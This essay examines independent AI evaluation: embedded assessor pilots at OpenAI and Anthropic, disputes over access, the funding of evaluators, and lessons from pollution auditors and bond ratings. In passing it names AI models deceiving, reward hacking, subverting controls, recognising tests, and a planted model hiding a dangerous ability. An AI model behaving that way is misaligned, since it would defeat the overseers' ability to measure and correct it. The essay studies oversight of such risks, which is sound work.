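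*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce will assess how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and "reward hacking", in which a model gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted. If these tests are weak, every reassuring result that OpenAI has based on them is less credible, so the project could be very useful. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing and workspace.

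**Goodfire** will use its tools for examining models' internals to monitor training runs and find faults. It will publish some of what it learns, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve the models. As thezvi points out, this looks a lot like contract work. The work may make the models safer without giving the public much reason to believe they are safer.

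The table compares the four arrangements with reasonably definite terms. Goodfire's and Accenture's are too vague to include.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | Six | Six | Unclear | Unclear |
| **Duration** | Unclear | Four months | Unclear | Six weeks from early December |
| **Questions** | Level of risk, incidents, company practices | Do models subvert controls, and would anyone notice? | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Do OpenAI's alignment tests work? |
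| **Access** | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Code, data, training records, saved versions of models | Saved versions, training and test records, monitoring records | A handful of models, raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents |
| **Exclusions** | Customer data, legal advice, usually model architecture | Anything outside agreed claims, models and periods; OpenAI may withhold more on technical, security or intellectual-property grounds | Anything outside the chosen run | Anything further that OpenAI declines to provide; no published results on internal-only models |
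| **Who selects staff for interview** | No selection; staff may share information as with a colleague | OpenAI, though Apollo may suggest names | Unclear | OpenAI |
| **Who may redact** | Anthropic, in narrow categories fixed in advance | OpenAI, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI | OpenAI, for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| **May the evaluator say that redactions matter?** | Yes | Yes | It may disclose major redactions, under OpenAI's stated practice | Yes |

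Transluce will examine at least one internal-only OpenAI model, but it cannot publish results about such models. Unlike an ordinary redaction, this ban means the public will read only about models that OpenAI has already released, even though Apollo's argument for embedding evaluators was largely that models can be dangerous before release.

If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can bypass OpenAI's management and take the matter to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the complete report, so someone other than the people who chose the redactions will see what they removed. Transluce will also tell the public which requests for further access OpenAI approved or declined, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This is probably the most useful term in the agreement,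 because it gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse access.

### What employees tell Apollo

Under its agreement, Apollo cannot publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can look for evidence in the logs and publish any finding. If the logs fall outside its agreed scope, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's statement. OpenAI might confirm it, correct it or refuse. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report only that it heard something relevant to one of its questions and that OpenAI would not attest to it.

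The rule is sensible because employees can be mistaken about work they were not directly involved in, and a casual remark should be checked before it is published as a finding. The rule may also protect the engineer, since a report that relied on a private conversation might reveal who had talked.

But the rule works badly for the statements that matter most, because OpenAI has a strong reason to withhold its attestation from damaging statements that Apollo cannot prove. A refusal should make readers suspicious, but perhaps only slightly, because OpenAI could also refuse in order to protect a trade secret or because the engineer was wrong.

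OpenAI's control over whom Apollo meets makes this worse. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That employee could not discuss a serious complaint about the company without its knowledge, and the dismissals were only weeks earlier.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Few people outside OpenAI think these terms amount to employee-like access. Transluce writes in its announcement that its access is "not comparable" to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of them seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Slack access matters because an evaluator could see what staff say to each other when they are not preparing an answer for an outsider.

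Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that OpenAI approves the members of some evaluation teams and the staff they interview. This may be an ordinary precaution. Transluce says OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, as any company would want to do before sharing its most valuable secrets. A veto on those grounds could still exclude a difficult critic, and outsiders might never learn the reason.

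A more serious gap, which thezvi identifies, is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An evaluator inside the company is unusually well placed to do this, and METR's agreement with Anthropic explicitly covers company practices. OpenAI's assessors will study its models, tests and monitors, though they might discover a broken commitment along the way.

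OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, wrote that OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI's plans with Transluce are some evidence that it will go further. The two intend to follow the pilot in early 2027 with an assessment that lasts about eight weeks and gives broader access.

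This is a reasonable defence of starting with a pilot, but it does not address what Altman promised. The lack of an industry standard doesn't prevent OpenAI from giving evaluators the same access as its own employees, and Anthropic had come close to doing this with METR a month earlier. Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to drop quietly. OpenAI has probably done what the Accord requires, but it has fallen well short of Altman's pledge.

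In December Apollo complained that OpenAI was not giving it even the access described in the announcement. Alex Meinke, its head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo's four questions cover training, testing, internal use and detection, and evidence from one part of one training process could hardly answer them all. Nightingale's researchers concluded that the access was not enough to assess the claims.

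Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access the company intended to give. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) also quotes Chen as saying he was disappointed at an "attempt to influence decision making" while discussions continued. Chen's word "initial" suggests that Apollo might get more access later, but his complaint also confirms that the two sides were still negotiating access weeks after OpenAI had announced the programme. At least the dispute was public, and Apollo had insisted on the right to describe the limits of its work, so readers of its eventual reports will know to check how much it saw.

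### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners. Because a large bank understands its own risks better than any outsider, regulators place examiners inside it to notice dangerous behaviour before it harms the public. Anthropic admits that the comparison is imperfect.

Like bank examiners, embedded evaluators are present every day, so they can learn things that an annual visitor would not think to ask about. They can also see commercial secrets without publishing them. METR has an advantage over bank examiners in that it can publish its findings, while examiners' findings about individual banks usually stay confidential.

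METR has much less power over Anthropic than a bank examiner has over a bank. An examiner works for a regulator that the bank did not choose and cannot dismiss, and that can demand records and order the bank to change its behaviour. METR has only the access that Anthropic agreed to give it, and if it finds something alarming, it can publish a warning but cannot make Anthropic act. The arrangement is voluntary, so Anthropic could presumably end it or decline to renew it.

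The prospect of losing access can influence evaluators even if Anthropic never threatens to withdraw it. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence told Reuters that evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that their privileged access involves a trade-off. But ending the arrangement soon after a critical report would look terrible, especially for a company that has urged its rivals to adopt the same practice. METR also doesn't depend on Anthropic for funding, so it could survive the end of the arrangement. However, the risk of embarrassment protects METR only while people are paying attention, and an evaluator that lost its place would also lose access to the next model.

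Scale is another difference. In reactions collected by Global Security Mag, some security professionals were enthusiastic, but Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Six people with employee-level access will receive far more documents than they can read, especially since they also have to design and run their own tests. If they report no problem in the areas they examined, that finding may be quite reliable for those areas, but readers need to know which areas they were.

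## Who pays for outside evaluation now

Outside evaluators are expensive to run because they compete with AI companies for the same researchers. Barnes writes in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR's recruiting depends to some degree on its fundraising, especially now that pay at AI companies has risen so fast. METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs". METR doesn't charge developers for its risk assessments, so other funders have to cover those salaries.

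Donors, governments, investors and the developers themselves fund outside evaluation. Any of them could influence what an evaluator studies or how it reports the results. There is direct evidence of this in some cases and only reasonable suspicion in others.

### The funders behind the system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), is the broadest survey of funding for AI evaluations. The study matched every evaluation in 75 public system cards to its evaluator and funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal and about 166 came from outsiders, or slightly more than two per card on average.

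The same outside evaluators appear in different developers' cards, and some of them receive money from the developers they help to evaluate. A small set of foundations, companies and governments also repeatedly funds these evaluators. The study found that this funding was significantly more concentrated than it would be if it were allocated by chance.

To illustrate such a comparison with invented numbers, suppose 60 grants each came from one of 20 equally likely funders. The busiest funder would usually account for six or seven of them. If one funder accounted for 25, chance would be a very poor explanation. But this is a weak test, because foundations specialise and some are far richer than others, so nobody would expect them to spread their grants at random. The result shows that a few funders matter a great deal, but it doesn't show that they have changed any evaluator's findings.

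The study could trace only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose, and some disclose much more than others. Epoch AI, for example, publishes the date and size of most large donations, but not the amounts it receives for its work with AI companies. METR sorts information, including details of its funding, into six levels of confidentiality, so some of those details may never become public. Because companies rarely publish their contracts, while foundations often publish their grants, the study probably understates commercial funding.

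The headline percentage also gives every evaluation equal weight, whether it was a month of expert red-teaming or an afternoon with a ready-made benchmark.

### Donors

In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That is about five times METR's annual revenue, which GiveRadar's charity profile, *Model Evaluation and Threat Research*, puts at $14 million. Donors may have spread their commitments over several years, in which case METR's spending will rise more slowly than if the money arrived all at once. METR's plans for the money include studying what AI agents can do by themselves, tracking how much AI is speeding up its own development, testing monitoring systems and investigating incidents.

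METR names more than 15 donors, including the Audacious Project (a funding initiative based at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. The list gives no amounts, so outsiders can't tell how much METR depends on any one donor.

Epoch AI's finances are easier to judge because its *Funders* lists donations, which add up to about $50 million since 2022. About 96% of that came from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), including $22.7 million in October 2026 alone. The total leaves out small gifts, contract income and one grant listed without an amount. Even so, Epoch AI would have to shrink drastically or find a great deal of other work if Coefficient Giving stopped giving.

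Coefficient Giving has supported several other organisations in the field. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support* records a grant of $2.18 million to Apollo. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research, secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), its main supporters include Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund also support both METR and Epoch AI.

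A donor can also affect tests by organisations it doesn't fund, by paying for the benchmarks they use. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, reports that Open Philanthropy made $28 million of grants for technical AI safety in 2024, about two-thirds of it for evaluations and benchmarks. Open Philanthropy notes that the British and American government institutes used two benchmarks it had funded when they evaluated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release: LAB-Bench, which tests biology skills, and Cybench, which tests hacking.

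Donors could most plausibly skew evaluation by deciding which questions get tested, without asking for a particular result. If a few foundations worry about pathogens and loss of control, there will be good tests for those dangers, and evaluators interested in something else will struggle to pay their staff. That could help explain why so few evaluators study whether AI is concentrating economic power.

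The overlap among funders is well documented, but its effect on evaluators' priorities is inferred from circumstantial evidence. Those priorities could instead have shaped who funds the evaluators, since people who already worried about these risks founded them and then looked for donors who agreed.

Depending on a few large grants also makes planning difficult. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article, reports that Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. The article's totals for Coefficient Giving contradict each other, so its figures may be unreliable. The drop may also be less dramatic than it looks, because charities can record a multi-year grant in the year the donor promises it. Redwood kept working by drawing on its reserves, but an organisation with smaller reserves would have had to please a donor quickly or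 close.

### Governments

Governments fund their own institutes, and Britain's has several times the budget of the American one. They also fund outside organizations. The UK AI Security Institute is a donor to METR, which also earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. Epoch AI has consulted for the same office and for the British government's science department.

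This money makes evaluators less dependent on foundations and developers, but it links organisations that readers may consider separate. If METR and UK AISI both report that a model is safe, their agreement is slightly weaker evidence when one helps to fund the other. METR has so many donors that the effect is probably small.

The evidence of political interference is much stronger. CAISI lost its leader and its right to publish assessments of models, which is the clearest documented example of a funder controlling an evaluator. The administration did this through appointments and orders, without needing to change CAISI's budget. A budget cut is a foreseeable danger that would draw less attention and could be just as effective, because an institute with fewer testers finds less and has no ban to complain about.

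Politicians also choose what gets evaluated. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the government to evaluate frontier models' hacking abilities before release, with up to 30 days of early access, according to Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors. Hacking is a sensible thing to test, but if the order brings no extra staff, evaluators will have less time to test for biological risks or loss of control, even if they think those are more urgent.

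### Fees from developers

Apollo Research and METR have opposite policies on payment. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in larger and older industries, so Apollo generally asks its clients to pay the market rate. It refuses work if the pay depends on the outcome, and it takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no compensation for assessing risks.

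Under Apollo's approach, the developer pays to have its own product checked, and the evaluator relies less on foundations. But a ban on pay that depends on results covers only the current contract, so an evaluator that hopes for another contract next year still has a reason to please the developer.

Repeat business between developers and evaluators is easy to find. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists Faculty among the outside contributors to Anthropic's biological tests, along with SecureBio, Signature Science and the consulting firm Deloitte. Anthropic later chose Faculty as an embedded evaluator, and pays Faculty's new owner, Accenture. OpenAI funded Epoch AI's development of FrontierMath and engaged Epoch AI again in 2026 to audit the benchmark's data. A client may return because the work was good, and none of these examples shows an evaluator softening a finding to win the next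 contract. Evidence of that would probably be in private drafts and emails.

Epoch AI has also worked with Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. It charges at least as much as industry consultants, so that it doesn't subsidise its partners, and spends any profit mainly on its public research. Before accepting a project, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes. Those are good rules, but because profits help fund the public research, losing a large client would leave less money for that too.

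The AI Safety Fund, which gave SecureBio the grant for its virology test, makes the evaluator somewhat less dependent on the company being evaluated, since no single developer can take the money back if its model gets an embarrassing result. But because the fund includes company money, it may still avoid tests that would embarrass all its backers. The virology test is some evidence against this, because a developer whose model scores high has to explain how it will stop people from misusing the model.

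### Free access

Testing a large model takes a lot of computing power, which developers often provide for free. The value is rarely public. One exception is MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, whose *Financial Transparency* values the ChatGPT Pro and Codex access that OpenAI donated in March 2026 at an estimated $120,000. An evaluator that runs thousands of long tasks could easily need much more than a training programme does.

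According to Barnes, several companies let METR use their models for free for research, even when it is not evaluating anything for them. Losing this free use would be expensive, but METR could perhaps cover the cost with donations. It could not buy access to an unreleased model if the developer refused to sell.

METR's account of its early-2026 pilot with four developers is the best evidence that this dependence changes an evaluator's behaviour. The companies could not veto the public report, but any of them could leave silently until it approved the release of its own information. Readers therefore can't know whether another company joined, disliked what METR found and left.

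METR writes that its need for strong working relationships affected the project's design, including the silent exit, and how readily it objected to redactions. It sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on safety or capabilities.

METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out weak and marginal claims is ordinary editing. The missing comparisons are a bigger loss, because people deciding which company to trust would want to know which had the worst safeguards. METR deserves credit for making this public. An evaluator that needs a developer's money as well as access to its models is presumably under more pressure, and may disclose less about it.

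Access also affects which companies come under scrutiny. METR lists 22 risk assessments, 19 of them done in partnership with developers. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers whose models anyone can download. Every closed model on which METR has published a separate evaluation came from OpenAI or Anthropic. This may partly reflect which models were the most advanced at the time, but it leaves the public knowing most about companies that cooperate. A developer can avoid a bad report by refusing access, and METR can do little about that even with more donations.

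A developer might even use access to encourage alarming results. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, argues that findings about dangerous abilities can benefit developers, because a model that is very good at hacking or planning is obviously powerful. Developers can promote such findings by choosing which evaluators get access and which results go into the system card. This is an inference from incentives, but it gives reason to doubt that companies always want evaluators to find nothing.

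### Venture capital

Investors have recently put large sums into commercial evaluators, with the biggest rounds going to companies that measure how useful or secure a model is. Pulse 2.0's *Vals AI Raises $40 Million Series A At $400 Million Valuation* reports that Vals AI's revenue has grown eightfold compared with the whole of 2025. Gray Swan, a security firm that began at Carnegie Mellon University, appears as an evaluator in 11 recent system cards, according to RegTech Analyst's *Gray Swan raises $40m to make AI deployment secure*. LMArena helps developers compare the quality of their models' output, and its valuation tripled in seven months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026).

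| Company | Amount raised in the round | Valuation | Investors include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals AI | $40 million | $400 million | Andreessen Horowitz (lead), 8VC, Bloomberg Beta, HRT Ventures |
| Gray Swan | $40 million | Not stated | Wing Venture Capital and Madrona (leads), Hudson River Trading, Samsung Next |
| LMArena | $150 million | $1.7 billion | Felicis and UC Investments (leads), Andreessen Horowitz |

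These three rounds total $230 million, about three times what METR raised in its record six months. Here too, some funders back more than one company. Andreessen Horowitz backs Vals AI and LMArena, and the trading firm Hudson River Trading has a stake in Vals AI and Gray Swan.

Vals AI spends its money on turning professional work into tests, keeping the questions private and running the tests quickly. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Investing in Vals* why Andreessen Horowitz invested. They say that Vals AI can produce results within hours of getting a model, and compare it to the credit-rating agencies Moody's and S&P, which give buyers a judgement they can trust when sellers know more. But the companies that Moody's and S&P rate usually pay for the ratings, so the comparison is less reassuring than Li and colleagues intend.

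Vals AI sells to both AI developers and the businesses that use their models. According to 8VC's *Announcing Our Investment in Vals*, developers use it to see how their models perform on real work, and businesses use it to decide which model to deploy. The businesses give Vals AI a strong reason to be accurate, because a bank that buys a poor model on its advice won't trust the next ranking. Developers may also want accurate results while they are improving a model, but once it is on sale they want high scores. Which pressure is stronger depends on how much each group pays. Investors who have valued the company at $400 million will expect it to keep growing, which makes it harder for Vals AI to risk offending any large customer. There is no documented case of Vals AI changing a score to keep a customer happy.

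Venture capitalists have also begun to fund evaluators that study catastrophic risks. In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was leaving the nonprofit that had housed it and becoming a public benefit corporation, a business with shareholders and a stated public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) argues that a nonprofit could not grow fast enough to meet demand for its work. Its first investment round, led by the venture firm 50Y, pays for a new product team, while philanthropy will continue to cover part of its governance work and research.

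The product is software that monitors AI coding agents, and Apollo is focusing first on customers at the forefront of building or using them. Some of these customers could be developers whose models Apollo evaluates. Apollo's published conflict-of-interest rules exclude grants and investments from those developers but do not mention selling them software.

This creates two opposite pressures. Apollo might go easy on a developer that buys its software, but it might also benefit from finding that models scheme, because its software is meant to catch scheming. Both are inferences, and Apollo has taken some precautions. One of its three board seats is for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first person in that seat is Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known AI forecaster. He can object to a decision, but the other two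 directors can outvote him.

### Shares in AI companies

An evaluator may also gain or lose money when an AI company's value changes. Apollo bars staff with a financial interest in a developer from evaluating it. The rule is useful because many evaluators hire from AI companies, and former employees may still own shares. It works only if staff declare what they own, and it could leave a small team short of people for an important test.

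Epoch AI invests some of its own funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, as part of a wider portfolio. It argues that any gains will give it more money when its work matters most. The hedge is clever, and Epoch AI deserves credit for disclosing it, but it gives an organisation that publishes influential research on the future of AI a financial interest in other people's optimism about AI. A single benchmark result is unlikely to move its portfolio much, and nothing suggests that the holdings have affected its research.

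Donors can also hold shares in AI developers. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* records a 2025 grant of $548,000, including matching money, from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* notes that Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million investment round in 2021. The grant is less than 1% of METR's 2026 commitments, so it is unlikely to give him much influence there.

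Tallinn has more potential influence over SaferAI, which rates developers' safety practices and gets most of its funding from him, according to the same article. SaferAI consistently ranks Anthropic first, but it has lowered the company's score from 2.2 out of 5 to the equivalent of 1.7. The drop doesn't suggest that Tallinn's money has bought favouritism, but it doesn't rule it out, because the lower score could still be too generous.

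METR's donation rules have become stricter. Barnes once wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. As worded, the rule does not exclude donations from investors.

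The rule may soon be harder to apply. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged in January 2026 to give away 80% of their wealth, most of which is presumably in Anthropic shares. The pledge names no recipients. METR would have to refuse a direct gift, but it also accepts money from pooled funds, such as Longview Philanthropy's, which combine many people's donations and choose the recipients. If some of this wealth enters such a fund, METR could receive part of it without any Anthropic employee choosing to send it there.

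## What happens when the tested company pays, and the alternatives

A company that chooses and pays its own evaluator can keep hiring evaluators until one passes its model. It can also rehire the lenient ones, which gives all evaluators a reason to be lenient. Economists call this payment arrangement "issuer-pays", after the bond market, where companies that issue bonds pay agencies to rate them.

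### Shopping around and repeat business

Two examples with invented numbers show how large these effects could be.

Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw, and each of three honest, independent evaluators has a 30% chance of missing it. If the company can hire only one, the model passes 30% of the time. But if the company can hide a failure and try another evaluator, the model fails only when all three catch the flaw. That happens about 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), so the company gets a pass about 66% of the time.

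In the earlier worked example, a pass from one such evaluator raised a reader's confidence in a safety claim from 80% to 93%. If the company could secretly try three such evaluators, a pass would justify only about 86% confidence, barely more than the company's own report would justify. Trying several evaluators helps the company less if they tend to miss the same flaws, and not at all if they always do. A public register of every evaluation a company commissions would remove most of the problem without changing who pays, because readers would see the failures too.

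The prospect of repeat business affects the evaluator's behaviour. Suppose a contract is worth $2 million, and the company rehires an evaluator 90% of the time after a pass but only 50% of the time after a failure. An evaluator that reports a failure then loses 40% of $2 million, or $0.8 million, in expected income. This incentive exists even if nobody offers a bribe or mentions next year's contract. If a third party assigns evaluators at random, an evaluator's chance of getting the next job doesn't depend on what it reports, so it no longer loses expected income by reporting a failure.

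Checking evaluators' work can also offset the loss, but the penalties have to be severe. If an inspector rechecked one job in five and caught every false pass among them, getting caught would have to cost the evaluator more than $4 million, the value of two contracts, for honesty to be more profitable.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that these incentives matter comes from a randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measure the plants' emissions three times a year and report to the environmental regulator. Auditors had to requalify every two years, could not audit a plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly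 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the rules for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors got a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
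- Engineering colleges rechecked a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system, and the colleges also took measurements at a sample of them. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that only 41% were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Auditors seem to have been inventing numbers that would pass without looking suspicious.

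Across all pollutants, the new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Under the old rules, about 44% of readings were really over the limit. Auditors passed roughly two-thirds of such readings under the old rules and about one in seven under the new ones, according to a rough estimate from the trial's averages that assumes auditors rarely failed a plant that was within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

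Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for the worst violations. More accurate reports changed what plants did because the regulator was willing to act on them.

The trial changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts needed each other, because a central pool does little if plants can still choose a lenient auditor, and auditors can take higher pay without doing better work if nobody checks it. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose sharply when the bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus helped by itself. But this evidence is weaker because the researchers did not randomize the bonus separately.

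The trial also did not show how to make companies pay into the pool, because the researchers raised the money themselves. It lasted only two years, which may have been too short for auditors and the colleges checking them to start colluding.

### Bond ratings

Credit-rating agencies resemble AI evaluators more closely than Gujarat's auditors do. They are well-known firms with reputations to protect, and they judge the chance that a borrower will fail to repay, which nobody can measure directly.

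Investors used to pay for bond ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Moody's had rated the same bonds, so a general improvement in the bond market could not explain the change.

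S&P's ratings rose only where the conflict of interest was greater, on bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. According to a 2011 summary of the study, which covered bonds issued between 1971 and 1978, the average rise was about a fifth of a rating category. That lowered the interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points and saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

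These findings are consistent with agencies flattering the companies that paid them, but the higher ratings could also have been more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same switch and found that agencies became relatively better and quicker at predicting defaults once issuers paid them. It attributes the improvement to companies sharing more private information with agencies they hire. AI developers could make a similar argument for hiring their own evaluators.

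Predicting defaults is the more direct test of accuracy, so the 2014 study seriously challenges the simple view that issuer payments bias ratings. But the two findings are compatible, because agencies might have learned more from issuers and also been somewhat lenient with their most valuable clients. If access explains the improvement, an AI evaluator could get the same benefit without a fee from the company it tests, as long as someone else guaranteed its access.

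The case against issuer-pays is stronger for the complicated mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) recount how banks that failed to get a top rating from one agency went to another. Duflo and colleagues also cite research that found one agency's internal surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than the team closer to the business. An evaluator might therefore reduce bias by separating the staff who judge a model from those who negotiate with its developer.

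Charging the people who use the ratings creates other conflicts of interest. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) reports preliminary evidence that raters lean towards conclusions that suit their clients' investments, though less so when the rated company has sophisticated investors. A similar conflict might arise in AI if an evaluator's client had already built a product on a model and didn't want it to be found unsafe.

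Readers can sometimes correct for bias. Badoer, Demiroglu and James, in *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice*, found that investors demand higher interest when an issuer-paid rating is more favorable than an investor-paid one. (The paper discloses that James had been a paid expert for S&P in litigation.) But investors can do this only because they have two ratings to compare, and someone reading about an unreleased AI model often has no second evaluation.

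### How well this evidence applies to AI

The rechecks in Gujarat worked because there was an agreed way to measure pollution. The colleges used the same methods as the auditors, at the same chimney or drain, and compared the results with a legal limit. If an auditor reported a reading just under the limit and a college soon afterwards found twice as much, the auditor would have to explain the difference.

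Honest evaluators can easily disagree about an AI model. One may be better at drawing out its abilities, or the model may recognise that it is being tested by one evaluator and not the other. If a recheck finds a danger that the original evaluator missed, the evaluator may have been lenient or may have used a weaker method. If neither finds a danger, both may have missed one. A bonus for accuracy would in practice reward evaluators for agreeing with whoever rechecked their work, which could discourage them from trying unusual methods.

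One solution is to test evaluators on problems with known answers. Kalkar and colleagues suggest mixing simulated cases into evaluators' ordinary work, so that they don't know when someone is testing them. A developer could, for example, train a model to hide a particular dangerous ability and hand it to an evaluator as a routine job. Enough such trials would give a direct estimate of how often the evaluator passes a flawed model, which readers now have to guess. However, the method needs a developer's help, and a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

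Random assignment is also harder in AI. The Gujarat trial had 42 audit firms in its first year, and they all did much the same job. Only a few organisations can test whether a model helps with virology, and they and specialists in hacking could not do each other's work. Choosing at random from a list of two is only a small improvement on letting the developer choose. AI evaluators also need time to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields like this, which would preserve much of the benefit of random assignment as long as the company had no say in choosing the next evaluator.

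The effect would probably also be smaller in AI. Gujarat's auditors wrote reports that the regulator barely read, because it assumed they were inaccurate. AI evaluators publish under their own names for expert readers, and one that invented results would risk its reputation. So there is probably much less fabrication for a reform to remove. AI evaluators are more likely to be lenient in ways that are hard to detect, such as asking a narrower question or describing a worrying result more gently. Duflo and colleagues expect reputation to help more in markets with few auditors, but note that American experience suggests reputation alone is not enough without oversight.

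Researchers could check bond ratings against later defaults. AI evaluations are harder to check because there have been far fewer AI models than rated bonds, and the disasters that evaluators are trying to prevent may never happen even if their tests are poor. It could therefore take a long time to learn whether changing who pays had made AI evaluations more accurate.

Much the same incentive applies to AI evaluators, who can want repeat business as much as any other auditor. This is a good reason to stop developers from choosing and paying their own evaluators, although nobody knows how much difference that would make.

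### Settling a dispute about air pollution

When two sides disagree about methods, a body they both fund can sometimes settle the argument. HigherGov, a website that tracks government contracts and grants, describes the Health Effects Institute as a partnership that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the American car industry set up to study the health effects of air pollution. The institute is over 45 years old, according to its *New Report on Air Quality Trends Associated with Unconventional Oil & Gas*.

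Its best-known check was of the Six Cities study, which Harvard researchers published in 1993. They had followed about 8,000 adults and found death rates 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. In 1997 the EPA relied partly on this study to justify new limits on fine particles. Industry groups and some members of Congress demanded the raw data, but the researchers had promised participants confidentiality.

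Harvard asked the Health Effects Institute to arrange an independent reanalysis. The institute chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, and the team got access to the confidential data. In 2000 it reported that it had closely reproduced the original result, and that the result mostly held up under other statistical methods. The reanalysis largely settled whether the Harvard team had analysed its data properly, but the political dispute continued. In 2013 a congressional committee subpoenaed the EPA for the data again.

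The check was persuasive partly because the institute took money from both the regulator and an industry that stricter rules could hurt, so neither could easily accuse it of speaking for the other. The funders also had little control over the science. Kalkar and colleagues explain that the institute has separate research and review committees, which are independent of the sponsors and of each other.

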